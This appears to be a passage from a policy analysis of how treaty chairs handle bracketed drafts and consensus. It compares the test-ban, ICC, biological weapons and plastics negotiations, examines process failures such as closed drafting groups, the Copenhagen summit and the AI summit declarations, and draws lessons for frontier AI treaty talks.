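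India blocked the treaty in August. It was also angry that Ramaker had declared the negotiations closed in June and then reopened the text for China. Australia took the draft to the General Assembly, where states adopted it on 10 September by 158 votes to 3, with 5 abstentions. Thirty years later, the treaty is still not in force. India, Pakistan and North Korea have never signed, the United States and China have signed but not ratified, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

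In a Conference on Disarmament record, one delegate praised Ramaker for not presenting the draft as "take it or leave it", then added that in practice the choice was between this treaty and none. The single-text method ends with that choice, and most states accepted the draft. India rejected it, at least partly because of a clause the chair had included to satisfy three other states.

### The International Criminal Court

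When delegates met in Rome on 15 June 1998 to create a permanent court for war crimes and genocide, their draft had 166 pages and more than 1,700 bracketed passages, according to Inter Press Service's *Brackets Surround Proposed ICC Statute* (1998). The United Nations' *Report of the Preparatory Committee* (1998) confirms the length, with the draft on pages 2 to 167, but the bracket count is the news agency's own and should be treated as approximate. The brackets covered basic questions, such as whether the court could impose the death penalty and whether the prosecutor could open an investigation without being asked.

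The Rome conference lasted five weeks, or about 25 working days. At ten minutes each, 1,700 brackets would take 283 hours, or 47 six-hour days. Delegates could save time by splitting into working groups, but that would not have settled how much power the court should have over countries that did not join it.

Philippe Kirsch of Canada chaired the main committee in place of Adriaan Bos, a Dutch diplomat who had fallen ill. *The Birth of the International Criminal Court* (2016) reports that Kirsch and the committee's other officers, its bureau, consulted delegations extensively and played a leading role in assembling the final package. The bureau issued a discussion paper on the hardest questions on 6 July, a narrower proposal on 10 July and the whole package during the last night. Delegations had less than a day to consider the complete text, but they had seen most of the difficult choices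 at least a week earlier.

The package let the court try a citizen of a country that had not joined, if the crime took place in a country that had. The United States could not accept this for its soldiers and proposed an amendment on the last day. Norway then moved that the committee take no action on the amendment. Qatar and China spoke against the motion, but delegates approved it by 113 votes to 17, with 25 abstentions (United Nations, 1998). Had delegates voted on the amendment itself, other governments would have wanted votes on theirs, and agreement on the package could have failed within hours.

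The conference adopted the statute by 120 votes to 7, with 21 abstentions, and the United States announced that it had voted no. The court opened in 2002 and has about 120 member states, including Britain and France. The United States, China, Russia and India are not members.

### The biological weapons protocol

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons but has no system for checking compliance. From 1995, a group of its member states tried to add one through a protocol. By 2001 their rolling text had reached 343 pages, according to USINFO (2001), a US government information service. Rissanen, who monitored the talks in Geneva for the Acronym Institute, put the number of brackets at about 1,400 in *Chair Releases His "Composite Text" for Verification Protocol* (2001). The group had seven weeks of scheduled negotiations left before a review conference in November.

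Tibor Tóth of Hungary probably prepared delegations for his text more carefully than the other three chairs did. He consulted them privately for months, as the Arms Control Association notes, and issued his proposals in separate "building blocks". By February the blocks covered 85 to 90% of the draft, and delegations had generally accepted the approach. On 30 March he combined the blocks into a 210-page "composite text" that proposed a solution to every open question.

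The European Union, Norway, New Zealand and South Africa had asked for such a text. China, Iran and Pakistan wanted to stay with the rolling text. The Acronym Institute reports that in April these three were still calling Tóth's version "reference" or "background" material, but that by the end of the session on 11 May most delegations had welcomed it as a basis for further negotiations. In July some fifty states, nearly all of those taking part, spoke in favour of the negotiations.

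On 25 July the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the group that the proposed mechanisms would not achieve their objectives and that "no modification of them" would change this. Tóth therefore could not meet the American objection by revising the text. The United States also rejected the idea of a binding protocol, according to the Acronym Institute, and the talks collapsed.

The fifty endorsements are weaker evidence of agreement than they look. Some diplomats suspected that colleagues had rushed to support the text to win easy credit, because they expected the United States to reject it anyway. Ward (2004), in *The BWC Protocol*, argues that the talks would have deadlocked even without the American decision, because some states had wanted to weaken the convention all along. The United States rejected the text before other governments had to decide on a final version, so nobody can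 test Ward's claim.

Timing may also have mattered. Tóth released his text ten weeks after George W. Bush became president, when, according to Rissanen, the new administration seemed to be turning away from multilateral treaties. An earlier composite text would have reached the Clinton administration, which might have been more willing to bargain over it. Chairs rarely mention elections in their work plans, but a chair who needs one government's agreement above all others should consider when that country holds elections.

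### The plastics treaty

In March 2022 the UN Environment Assembly opened talks on a binding treaty covering "the full life cycle of plastic", to be finished by the end of 2024. Governments have disagreed ever since about whether the life cycle includes producing plastic. They also disagree about whether they can vote. Rule 38.1 of the draft rules of procedure would allow a vote when consensus fails, but delegations bracketed it, and in 2023 they recorded their disagreement about it and continued negotiating. At the start of the Busan session in November 2024, India, Russia, the Arab Group and others insisted on consensus for all decisions of substance, and the committee proceeded on that basis, according to *Summary of the First Session of the Fifth Session* (Kantai, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024).

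The committee had tried to tidy up its bracketed text in Ottawa that April. Small groups were to merge duplicate proposals without dropping anyone's position, and the result was still full of brackets. Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2024), a reporting service that covers environmental talks, mocked it by bracketing almost every word of the treaty's name. The exercise still helped, because it got delegations to set out their positions to one another for the first time, halfway through the fourth of five scheduled meetings. Some had not heard the reasons behind opposing views before.

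The Ottawa text was 68 pages long. Luis Vayas Valdivieso, the Ecuadorian chair, replaced it with his own drafts, and on the last full day in Busan he issued a 22-page Chair's Text. He had dropped the article on the treaty's scope since the previous version. South Africa complained that he had also left out a finance proposal supported by more than 110 countries. Delegations accepted the text as the basis for the next session only because Vayas confirmed that all of it was in brackets and anyone could propose changes.

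At the plastic pollution treaty talks in Geneva in August 2025, the text began with 371 brackets and had almost 1,500 after four days, according to AFP's *UN plastic pollution treaty talks progress not 'sufficient'* (2025). The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 9 August 2025* (2025) puts the later count at 1,488 and records that the draft had grown from 22 to 34 pages. Delegations were therefore adding about 280 brackets a day, nearly eight times as many as one group could clear at ten minutes each. AFP also reports that the draft did not show who had proposed what, so a bracket could represent the position of one country or of most countries present.

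Vayas closed the working groups on 13 August, a day before the deadline, and circulated a new draft without articles on scope or production. Countries that wanted binding limits called it too weak, while oil producers told him it crossed their "red lines", according to TRT World. India considered it a "good enough" starting point. The next day about 15 countries, led by Chile and Japan, worked privately on a package covering production, finance, plastic products and decision-making. One delegate called these the first really constructive conversations of the session.

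Vayas sent out a revised draft at 12:48 a.m. on 15 August. Less than six hours later he told the plenary that the committee had finished its work without agreement. Japan regretted that he had not adequately used the small group's results. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 5–15 August 2025* (2025) counts four versions of the treaty under consideration by then. Saudi Arabia, for the Arab Group, wanted the record to show that states had rejected the August drafts, but Uruguay, Switzerland and others replied that the last one had only failed to get consensus. The argument mattered because a rejected draft would be hard to use as the basis for the next session.

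IISD reports that Vayas stepped down in October 2025. Delegations could not agree on a successor in February 2026, so they elected Julio Cordano of Chile by secret ballot. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that 155 members voted in the first round. Members still cannot agree to adopt a treaty by majority vote, although the election shows that the committee can choose its chair that way.

Cordano has been more cautious in naming his drafts. In August 2026 he issued an "Aid to Negotiations", an informal document to help organise a meeting of heads of delegation in Bangkok. Environmental groups complained that it weakened the provisions on production, and Cordano replied that member states would decide the content, according to Packaging Insights' *UN Global Plastics Treaty*. CNA's *Plastic treaty talks chair sees deal possible in March* (2026) reports that on 1 October he thought a deal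 was possible in March. KSL's *Plastics treaty chair seeks common ground as countries divided over plastic-production limits*, an Associated Press story of 5 December, reports that countries were still divided over production limits, with talks due to resume in Nairobi in March 2027.

### The four results compared

| Negotiation | Bracketed draft | Chair's text | Decision rule | Text adopted? | Did the states that mattered most join? |
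|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test ban | About 1,200 brackets in January 1996 | Complete draft on 28 May 1996; final version on 14 August | Consensus in Geneva, then a vote in the General Assembly | Yes, 158 to 3 | Partly. The five declared nuclear powers signed, but only Britain and France have ratifications in effect; India never signed |
| Criminal court | 166 pages; over 1,700 bracketed passages by a press count | Bureau's package on 17 July 1998 | Vote | Yes, 120 to 7 | Partly. Britain and France joined; the United States, China, Russia and India did not |
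| Biological weapons protocol | 343 pages; about 1,400 brackets | Composite text on 30 March 2001 | Consensus | No | No treaty to join; the United States rejected it |
| Plastics treaty | 34 pages; 1,488 brackets in August 2025 | 1 December 2024, then 13 and 15 August 2025 | Consensus in practice; voting rule disputed | Not by December 2026 | No treaty to join yet |

The number of brackets in a draft was a poor guide to whether states would agree on a treaty. The criminal court's draft had the most in total, and states adopted a treaty five weeks later. The biological weapons draft failed with about four brackets a page, compared with ten for the court and 44 for plastics. The autonomous weapons text had almost no brackets, but governments still couldn't agree to negotiate a treaty from it. The counts aren't strictly comparable, because some observers counted pairs of brackets and others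 may have counted each mark. If the plastics figure counts opening and closing marks separately, that draft had 744 disputed passages rather than 1,488.

Whether states could vote separates the successes from the failures much better than the kind of text they used. All four negotiations had a chair's text, but states adopted a treaty only in the two where they could vote. The test ban failed under consensus and succeeded after Australia moved it to a forum that did not require consensus. The Law of the Sea convention fits the same pattern. It was negotiated from chairs' texts and adopted by a vote, and the United States did not join.

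Requiring consensus doesn't always prevent adoption, though. The World Trade Organization's members adopted their fisheries agreement by consensus after leaving out its most disputed part. Vayas tried something similar by removing production from the plastics draft. It failed because many governments considered production the reason for having a treaty, and feared that an agreement on waste alone would hold back stronger rules for decades. A chair of AI talks who left out training would meet the same objection from countries that worry mainly about what developers might build next.

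States can adopt a text by vote, but the vote can't make the losing states join. That drawback was acceptable for the criminal court, which can try crimes committed on its members' territory whether or not the United States belongs. It was more serious for the test ban, although the declared nuclear powers refrained from known test explosions for at least the next quarter of a century. It would be more serious still for a limit on AI training if the United States or China were among the losing states.

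### Selection and rival explanations

Chairs tend to write their own text once talks are stuck. Their texts are therefore used mostly in the hardest negotiations, which would make them look less effective than they are. The invented figures below show how large this effect could be across 100 negotiations, half easy and half hard, with chairs stepping in mostly in the hard ones.

| | Agreements in easy talks | Agreements in hard talks | All talks |
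|---|---|---|---|
| Brackets throughout | 32 of 40 (80%) | 1 of 10 (10%) | 33 of 50 (66%) |
| Chair's text | 9 of 10 (90%) | 12 of 40 (30%) | 21 of 50 (42%) |

In this example, a chair's text improves the odds of agreement in easy talks and triples them in hard ones, but a reader who looked only at the last column would conclude that bracketed text works better.

The opposite bias is also possible, because a careful chair waits until agreement looks close before publishing a clean text and may then get credit for a deal that governments were about to make anyway. Ramaker did wait, and by the summer of 1996 the United States was so keen to finish that it supported his draft as it stood, so it is hard to say how much his drafting contributed to the result.

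Four cases would be too few to settle this even without selection effects. If they were a random sample, two adoptions out of four would be compatible with any true success rate between about 7% and 93% (95% confidence interval). All four also moved to a chair's text, so there is no comparison with similar talks that kept their brackets to the end.

Governments' interests explain much of what happened. In 1996 the five declared nuclear powers were willing to stop testing, and in 1998 a large majority of states wanted a court even without the United States. In 2001 the American government did not want any protocol. Better drafting would probably not have saved the negotiations, since Tóth had consulted for months and published most of his text in advance, and almost every participant supported the talks. The remaining states could have tried to take his text to the General Assembly, as Australia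 had done with the test-ban treaty in 1996. They didn't, perhaps because a verification system without the American biotechnology industry would have been worth much less.

Drafting still affected some results. Ramaker's text required 44 listed states to ratify the test ban before it could take effect. This gave India a specific reason to block the treaty and has kept it out of force. Ramaker may have had no better option, because Britain, China and Russia had insisted on the condition.

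The most useful comparison is within the plastics talks, where the governments, the week and the decision rule were the same. Delegations in the finance group asked its two co-chairs to write a new version of the article from a table of everyone's views, and accepted the result as a constructive basis for negotiation. Delegations working on plastic products went through their article line by line, and it grew much longer. Then Vayas replaced the finance text with his own, which nobody in the group had asked for. One delegate called this "jarring", and others felt it had damaged the trust they had built up. Finance may have been an easier subject than plastic products, so the comparison between the two groups is weak. The comparison between the two finance texts is stronger, and it suggests that delegations care a great deal about whether they asked for a chair's draft.

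Systematic research is of limited help. Tallberg explains why governments give chairs power and how chairs use it, but does not measure whether a single text leads to more treaties than bracketed text does. Klein and colleagues measured the results of single-text bargaining, but between two computer agents with no parliaments or allies. A proper test would need dozens of negotiations, matched by decision rule and by how far apart governments were before any chair stepped in. Bracket counts at regular intervals would also help, and secretariats could easily publish them.

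### When to keep brackets and when to change

On this evidence, neither form is better in general. A chair of frontier AI talks should choose according to the state of the negotiation.

| State of the talks | Text to use |
|---|---|
| Delegations have not yet explained their positions to each other | Bracketed draft, with the sponsor's name on each bracket |
| A full reading is over and the number of brackets is level or rising | Outline that prints the disputed wording next to a clean proposal |
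| Most delegations ask for a single text, and the main states have said which clauses they cannot accept | Chair's single text |
| A state the treaty cannot do without rejects any binding rule on the subject | Neither, until sponsors narrow the subject or persuade that government |

Brackets are useful early on because delegations learn from arguing over them. In the plastics talks, delegations had these arguments in the fourth of five sessions, which left too little time to use what they had learned. An AI negotiation should hold its bracketed reading in the first or second session. The secretariat can then count the brackets every evening. If the number is still rising after a full reading, or the same delegations keep restoring the same words, more line-by-line work will probably lengthen the draft without bringing delegations closer to agreement.

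By then the remaining disputes usually depend on one another, as notice of training runs and access to chips did in the invented clause, so a single text is most useful at this stage.

**Mandate.** Delegations need to make two decisions before the chair writes a text. The first is the mandate for the talks, including what the treaty covers and how states will adopt it. The plastics committee left both questions open, and Vayas could not settle them in either of his August drafts. If an AI mandate mentions "the life cycle of frontier models", delegations should say at the first session whether this includes training. The second decision is to ask the chair for a text. The meeting report should record that request and what happens to the old draft. Russia accepted Vayas's first text in Busan partly because the 68-page version stayed available on an equal basis, and the chair gives up very little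 by allowing such a reservation.

**Trust.** Delegations are more likely to accept a chair's text if it contains few surprises. Tóth published his in pieces, and Kirsch's bureau tried out its answers to the hardest questions before the last night. The plastics working groups' own co-chairs apparently did not expect the draft of 13 August. A chair should keep any wording a group has already accepted and explain each exception in a note. If the chair reopens a "final" text for one powerful state, others should get the same chance, even if only for a day. An unrequested or secret draft can do lasting damage, as happened at the Copenhagen climate talks in 2009.

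A chair has to find out whether a government objects to a clause or to the whole treaty. China's demand about inspections in 1996 concerned a number, so the chair could propose a different one, but Mahley's statement in 2001 concerned the whole project. The simplest way to find out is to ask each main government in private which changes would let it accept the text. If it names some, the chair can start building a package. If the United States replied that no change would make binding rules on training acceptable, the chair would do better to drop those rules for now and write a text on incidents and testing than to spend a year refining them. Sponsors who insisted on training rules would then have to decide whether a treaty without the United States was worth having.

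Delegations had six weeks to study Ramaker's outline, and another 78 days passed between his first complete draft and the final one. Vayas's August drafts came two days apart. Tóth's text was public for almost four months and failed anyway, so time doesn't guarantee agreement. But a technical AI text needs at least as long as the test ban did, because ministries will have to consult engineers and companies. On a reasonable schedule, the chair would issue an outline about five months before the deadline and a complete draft about three months before it, with a break after each so that delegates can get new instructions. If less than a month remains and delegations haven't seen the main compromises, the chair should ask for another session before issuing a clean text.

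## Process failures that cost consensus

Delegations sometimes reject a text they could have accepted, because they object to how it was prepared. They usually complain on the last night, when the chair can do little about it, though the warning signs were often visible months earlier. AI talks have already had several of these process failures on a small scale.

### Drafting behind closed doors

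Nearly every treaty negotiation moves to a small group at some point, because dozens of delegations can't edit a sentence together. Resentment starts when people who expected to be included find out that they aren't.

In September 2022 the Council of Europe's AI committee set up a Drafting Group open only to potential parties to the convention, according to the Council's *2nd Plenary Meeting, Meeting Report* (2023). That kept out civil society groups and companies but let in the United States and Canada, which aren't Council members. But according to the International Chamber of Commerce's *Third Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the committee never formally approved the group by consensus. It reports that the United States proposed the group, Canada and Britain spoke in favour, and the minutes then presented the proposal as a decision. Statewatch's *Council of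 Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence* quotes a Euractiv report that made the same allegation, in which anonymous sources added that the United States had put pressure on the secretariat.

The dispute over the minutes mattered because, if no decision had been on record, a few unhappy delegations could have kept the group open by withholding their agreement. Once a decision was recorded, they had to persuade everyone else to reverse it. In January 2023 six outside organisations asked to join the group, or at least to observe without speaking. Four member states supported closer observation, according to the Council of Europe's *3rd Plenary Meeting, Meeting Report* (2023). Britain and the EU then suggested keeping the existing arrangement, and ICC reports that the other countries agreed. The committee resolved "Not to revise" the earlier decision, according to the Council of Europe's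 *List of Decisions* (2023).

Officials told Wade Hoxtell that a states-only group would work faster and let delegations speak more candidly, because positions had been leaking. His *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2025) draws on interviews with people involved in the talks. According to Euractiv, Washington likewise wanted to keep countries' positions from becoming public. The fear of leaks was reasonable, since Statewatch published the first draft that same month, together with comments from several governments. Thomas Schneider, the committee's chair, said outsiders had already taken a full part in the preparatory work from 2019 to 2021. He offered them a full meeting before and after every drafting session, and each new text within days, with the reasons for the changes.

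In *The Council of Europe Creates a Black Box for AI Policy* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), three critics from the Center for AI and Digital Policy replied that the closure contradicted the committee's own terms of reference, which called for meaningful participation by civil society. They also disputed the precedent of the 2001 cybercrime convention, which the Council of Europe had drafted in private but which dealt with police cooperation. They thought the Council's data protection convention was a much closer match for AI, and civil society had taken part in updating it.

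The minutes are the first place to look for signs of this failure, especially decisions that people who attended don't remember taking. Confidential drafts are another sign. Hoxtell found that representatives of outside groups couldn't show the Drafting Group's texts to their own members, so they had trouble collecting comments. By July 2023 the groups were protesting again, in ECNL's *Council of Europe must not water down their human rights standards* (2023).

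States still reached consensus and approved the convention in March 2024, but the closure lost the committee the support of some of the people who will have to make the treaty work. At the final session, the network of European human rights institutions objected to both the content of the draft and the way the committee had examined it, according to the Council of Europe's *10th Plenary Meeting, Meeting Report* (2024). The timetable was part of the problem. The session began with drafting and ended with the full meeting, and De Capitani calculated beforehand, in *CoE Convention on AI, Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law*, that this would give outsiders less than 24 hours with the revised text. According to Council of Europe minutes, the secretariat had introduced this order in late 2023 to give those outside the drafting group the best chance to be heard, but that only works if they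 have time to read the text between the two sessions.

Secrecy also made it harder to know whom to lobby, and a campaigner relying on the public record could easily have pressed the wrong delegation. De Capitani seems to have thought that the Americans wanted national security left out of the convention. Hoxtell's interviewees remembered the Americans arguing to include it and the European Commission refusing because EU member states had given the Commission no mandate on the subject.

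The organisers closed the drafting partly to keep the United States in the negotiations, and it signed the convention. But Hoxtell thinks American ratification highly unlikely under Trump, so the United States may never join despite this concession. By September 2026 only the EU had ratified the convention, which needs five ratifications to take effect, according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026). The closed drafting probably isn't why governments have been slow, since many treaties wait years for parliaments.

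A frontier AI treaty would probably need a closed drafting group too, because otherwise the companies could watch governments decide how to regulate them. The chair can make the closure tolerable with little effort. The secretariat should read out the decision to close the group before the end of the meeting where it is made, so that nobody can dispute it later. Outsiders should get at least a week between a drafting session and the full meeting. Outside groups could also elect two or three people to sit in without speaking, on condition that they report arguments but not who made them. That would meet the officials' worry about leaks fairly well, though a government testing a large concession would still want to talk privately with the chair.

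### The host's secret text

A host that expects the official talks to stall may write a compromise in private and hold it back until the final days. If the draft leaks, delegations conclude that the real negotiation has been happening without them.

Process failures helped prevent consensus at the UN climate summit in Copenhagen in December 2009. Denmark had prepared a compromise, soon known as the "Danish text", and someone leaked it in the first week. *The management of multilateral negotiations* (Monheim, 2015) describes how about 30 leaders then worked on the final deal while some 90 other heads of state and government waited outside. The last session included only the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa. All the main powers supported the deal, but many of the excluded governments objected to how it had been reached. The summit only "took note" of it, so it did not have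 the status of a UN decision.

The Danish organisers were divided even before the leak. The climate ministry and the prime minister's office were rivals, and the climate minister's principal adviser resigned a few weeks before the summit. One organiser later admitted that "speaking with two tongues" had let countries play games with them. When the leaders arrived, the prime minister took over from the climate minister as conference president, although he had much less experience of such talks. On the closing night he called for a vote on the compromise, then told the delegates that he didn't know "your rules". The same split could easily open between the foreign and technology ministries of a country hosting AI talks, and delegations would notice it early because the two ministries would give different answers to the same question.

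Mexico hosted the next summit, in Cancún in 2010, and set out to do the opposite. It settled the rivalry between its ministries early and made its foreign minister, Patricia Espinosa, president of the conference. Mexican officials visited governments that had felt ignored, including Venezuela, Nicaragua and Bolivia. Any party could join the small meetings on the hardest questions. The hosts repeatedly said that there was "no Mexican text".

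Espinosa released a compromise text on the last day, and delegates gave her a standing ovation. The text was consistent with her promise not to present a draft written before delegations had spoken, because it came out of consultations they had been free to attend. Bolivia alone still objected. Consensus usually means that no party objects, but Espinosa ruled that there was consensus, and the other parties accepted her ruling. A president whom they trusted less could hardly have done that, and the Danish prime minister had also faced several objectors rather than one.

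Monheim compared the two summits in his research at the London School of Economics. He interviewed 55 people for about an hour each, including senior negotiators from every coalition, UN officials and organisers from both host countries. *The 'power of process'* (Monheim, 2016) also draws on his observation of the talks. The table gives some of the results.

| Interviewees' view | Copenhagen | Cancún |
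|---|---|---|
| The process was transparent | 0% | 76% |
| The process was inclusive | At most 3% | 87% |
| They supported the president | Nobody thought the prime minister kept his authority | 95% |

Monheim concludes that the management of the talks explains much of why one summit failed and the next, a year later, succeeded. Management changed a great deal in that year. The costs of climate policy and the balance of power among countries hardly changed, so they can't explain the different outcomes.

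The percentages are less convincing than they look, because the interviewees knew how each summit had ended, and people who remember a failure tend to remember the organisation as bad too. Other conditions besides management had also changed between the summits. Delegates at Cancún had the Copenhagen compromise to build on, and many feared that a second failure would end the UN climate talks. Monheim reports both effects himself.

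*The 'power of process'* (Monheim 2013) adds two more pairs of negotiations. World trade talks broke down in Seattle in 1999 and were launched in Doha in 2001, and talks on genetically modified organisms failed in Cartagena in 1999 and succeeded a year later. The failure came first in every pair, so the negotiators who succeeded had an earlier draft to work from and a recent failure in mind. More pairs in the same order can't show whether better management or a second attempt explains the success. A better test would be talks that were well run the first time and badly run the second. The biological weapons talks are a partial counterexample, because they collapsed even though Tibor Tóth consulted patiently for months.

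Despite these doubts, it remains true that excluded governments at Copenhagen attacked how a few countries had made the deal, and that almost all of them adopted an agreement built on it a year later. Global Policy's *Book Review* finds Monheim's case persuasive for talks that need consensus and involve only narrowly overlapping interests. Talks on frontier AI fit that description quite well, though the interests involved may not overlap at all.

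A chair can still draft privately, but it is safer to announce this, tell delegations when they will see the draft and which proposals it uses, and then send it to all of them at the same time. The French hosts of the 2015 Paris climate summit studied Copenhagen for years, according to the Fridtjof Nansen Institute, a Norwegian research centre, and built their text from the parties' own contributions. The institute also recommends getting the major powers to agree beforehand. This risks repeating the five-country meeting in Copenhagen unless the agreement comes early enough for others to respond. The United States and China announced their climate targets together in November 2014, a year before Paris, which gave other countries that time. If those two governments agree on an AI incident clause, they should publish it months before a UN session and submit it as a proposal that others may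 amend.

### Declarations finished before the summit

Before a summit, the host's officials usually settle the declaration with other governments. Ministers then either sign it or decline to. If each summit has a new host and no standing mandate, the host can also change the topic, and nobody has to explain what happened to the last summit's promises.

The AI summits have drifted in this way since 2023. At Bletchley Park in England, governments recognised the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. In Seoul six months later, ministers went further and promised to work out the thresholds at which a frontier model's risks would become severe, and to make proposals before the next summit, in France. China attended the Seoul meeting but didn't sign.

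The Paris statement of February 2025 had no thresholds. It praised the earlier summits for their work on safety and promised to address risks to the integrity of information, but left out catastrophic harm. The United States and Britain refused to sign. The New Delhi text of February 2026 dropped even general language about risk. The full version, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never uses "frontier", "risk" or "safety". The closest it comes to the subject of Bletchley is a short section on secure and trusted AI, which recognises "industry-led voluntary measures" and the importance of better understanding "potential security aspects".

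| Summit | Signatories | United States | China | On frontier risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Signed | Signed | Possible catastrophic harm |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers) | 27 countries and the EU | Signed | Did not sign | Thresholds for severe risk, to be worked out |
| Paris, February 2025 | 61 countries | Refused | Signed | No mention of catastrophic harm |
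| New Delhi, February 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and a UN farming fund | Signed | Signed | None |

The one-day delay in New Delhi to collect more names shows that the hosts were trying to maximise the number of signatories. On the Friday, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, described a "huge consensus" on the declaration but wouldn't give details. He already had more than 70 signatories and hoped for over 80, according to Arab News' *Global AI summit in India still without final statement* (2026). The Free Press Journal's *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that three more countries joined after the summit. The final list includes both Russia and Ukraine, and both Israel and Iran. It also includes China, although TIME found it all but absent from the summit.

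Governments made their strongest commitments on frontier models at Seoul, even though the number of countries signing more than tripled in just over two years. The thresholds promised there were the closest that so many governments had come to a common definition a treaty could use, but the promise lapsed without any government having to vote against it.

The hosts had reasons for their choices. Britain had invited a small group to Bletchley, and most of the world's governments worry more about getting access to AI than about catastrophic risk. India gave those governments the text they wanted, on computing resources and skills, but it could have done so without dropping catastrophic risk.

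An early sign of drift is the name on the invitation. The first meeting was called the "AI Safety Summit", the one in Paris the "AI Action Summit", and the one in New Delhi the "AI Impact Summit". Another sign is a host who advertises the number of signatories before the wording. The simplest fix would be for each declaration to open with a list of what the previous one promised and what has happened since, so that a host who wanted to drop a promise would have to delete it publicly. Summits could also issue two texts, a broad one for all participants and a narrow one on frontier models for those willing to sign it. Leaders and ministers already signed separate documents in Seoul.

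### Late texts and small delegations

Large delegations can handle a bad timetable because they can divide up the parallel meetings and sleep in shifts. If five groups meet at once, a delegation of twenty can send four people to each, while a delegation of two misses at least three. The small delegation then has to decide on a complete text after midnight, with more to check and less rest than the larger ones. Both the plastics talks and the last day of the autonomous weapons talks ended this way.

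Language differences widen the gap. Informal groups often work only in English, and interpreters leave when their shift ends. A translator who manages 2,000 words a day needs four days for an 8,000-word treaty draft. A team of four could finish it in one day, with some loss of consistency, but not overnight. A delegate who has to phone home about the wording may therefore have to translate it aloud for a minister.

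The Council of Europe committee had early signs of two problems, late documents and limited online access. In January 2023 the chair apologised because the secretariat had finished the revised draft only the week before, and the committee asked for future documents "well in advance". Some delegations also wanted to follow every meeting online, which the drafting sessions did not yet allow. In September 2022 the committee had considered running several working groups in parallel, though some members doubted that anyone could coordinate them. It settled on a single group, which is slower but lets small delegations follow everything, even if they can send only one person.

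The clearest example of the damage is the 2024 UN biodiversity conference in Cali, Colombia. The final session ran past its scheduled end and through the night into Saturday 2 November. Many delegates, especially from poorer countries, had flights they couldn't afford to change. By morning so many had left that the conference no longer had the two-thirds of parties it needed to take decisions, and the president had to suspend it in the middle of a dispute over funding. Governments reached a compromise on funding in Rome almost four months later. They might have needed the extra time anyway, because rich countries opposed the new fund that others wanted. But without a quorum, the conference couldn't take the other remaining decisions either.

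Empty seats are the sign to look for. A secretariat can count, session by session, how many small delegations are present and how many speak, and tell the chair when the numbers fall. The repairs are mostly dull and cheap by the standards of an international conference:

- Hold no more than two groups at once, and never on linked clauses.
- Stop at a fixed hour. A text that isn't out by the evening waits for the next full day.
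- Pay for travel and hotels until two days after the scheduled end.
- Let officials at home follow by video, including the drafting sessions.

A small foreign ministry may have nobody who can judge the effect of lowering a training threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 operations. The secretariat should employ a few engineers whom any delegation can consult in confidence. Otherwise small states will have to ask the United States, China or a company, each of which has a stake in the answer. Some will prefer to object, because that is safer for a diplomat than agreeing to a number nobody in their government understands.

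### Bad process or incompatible interests?

A sceptic would answer that procedure is the excuse for failed talks, not the reason. Complaining about procedure is easier for a government than admitting that it doesn't want an agreement, so failed talks will always produce such complaints. Monheim accepts part of this. He notes that delegates who dislike an outcome may use the process to block it, and writes that "even a perfect process cannot convince parties to act against their interests".

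One way to tell whether a negotiation failed because of its process or because governments disagreed on substance is to look at what happened next. If the same governments later accepted much the same text from a better-run negotiation, the process was probably at fault. If they kept refusing under every format, or signed only a text stripped of its substance, the process was probably not at fault.

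The American position on AI looks like a conflict of interests by this test. Michael Kratsios, who led the US delegation in New Delhi, rejected global governance of AI outright. On the same day, the United States signed a bilateral declaration with India for an approach "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation", according to Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'*. The United States then also signed the summit declaration, which was consistent with its position because the declaration governs nothing. A year earlier, in Paris, it had refused to sign a text it thought might lead to regulation. Between the two summits, the wording changed more than the procedure, and American policy didn't change.

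Britain's refusal to sign in Paris is harder to explain, because its stated objections can't have been the whole reason. The government complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't deal properly with national security. An open round of amendments could in principle have met both points. But Britain later endorsed the New Delhi text, which is no clearer about governance and doesn't mention national security. It may not have wanted to sign in Paris without the Americans.

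The Biden administration held one formal round of talks on AI with China, in Geneva in May 2024. The two sides issued separate accounts afterwards. Washington had raised China's misuse of AI, while Beijing had protested against American restrictions on its AI industry and wanted the UN to be the main channel for global rules. No second round followed under Biden. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, attributes the modest results so far to China's belief that it can catch up. Chinese officials say the United States is trying to hold China back in the name of safety. On either explanation, China won't accept a cap that freezes the American lead, and no change in procedure would alter that. A package that included access to chips might, if Washington were willing to agree to one.

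In Hoxtell's account of the Council of Europe talks, American negotiators could accept binding rules only for public bodies and companies working for them, because Congress had given the administration no authority to regulate other companies' AI. Opening the Drafting Group to observers would not have changed American law, but excluding them was a procedural choice that states could have made differently without giving up much.

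| Failure | What happened next | Would a better process have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen, 2009 | Almost all the same governments adopted an agreement built on the compromise a year later | Probably |
| Exclusion from the Council of Europe's drafting | States adopted the treaty; observers still objected | Yes |
| Limits on the Council of Europe treaty's scope | The United States and the EU each kept their exclusion | No |
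| Loss of the Seoul thresholds | Two later summits left them out | Partly; governments would have had to discuss them, but might not have agreed |
| US refusal in Paris, 2025 | Signed a weaker text in 2026 | No |
| Suspension in Cali, 2024 | Compromise on money in Rome in 2025 | The lost quorum, yes; the dispute over a fund, no |

States broke silence more than once over the UN's AI resolution but adopted a revised text within weeks, so these were process failures like the one in Copenhagen. Russia's refusal to negotiate on autonomous weapons is more comparable to the American refusal in Paris.

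For frontier AI, this means that careful procedure matters most on subjects where the main governments already want an agreement. The best current example is the incident channel, which Washington and Beijing both say they want. A leaked draft or a muddled announcement could lose an agreement that was within reach. In talks on a training cap, good procedure would mainly keep other states from walking out while Washington and Beijing decide.

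A chair can test whether a procedural objection is sincere during the negotiation, without waiting a year to see whether a second attempt at agreement succeeds. When a delegation objects that it had too little time, the chair should give it an extra week. If the delegation then proposes changes to the text, the complaint was probably sincere. If it raises another procedural complaint instead, the chair should stop adjusting the timetable and find out what the government wants.

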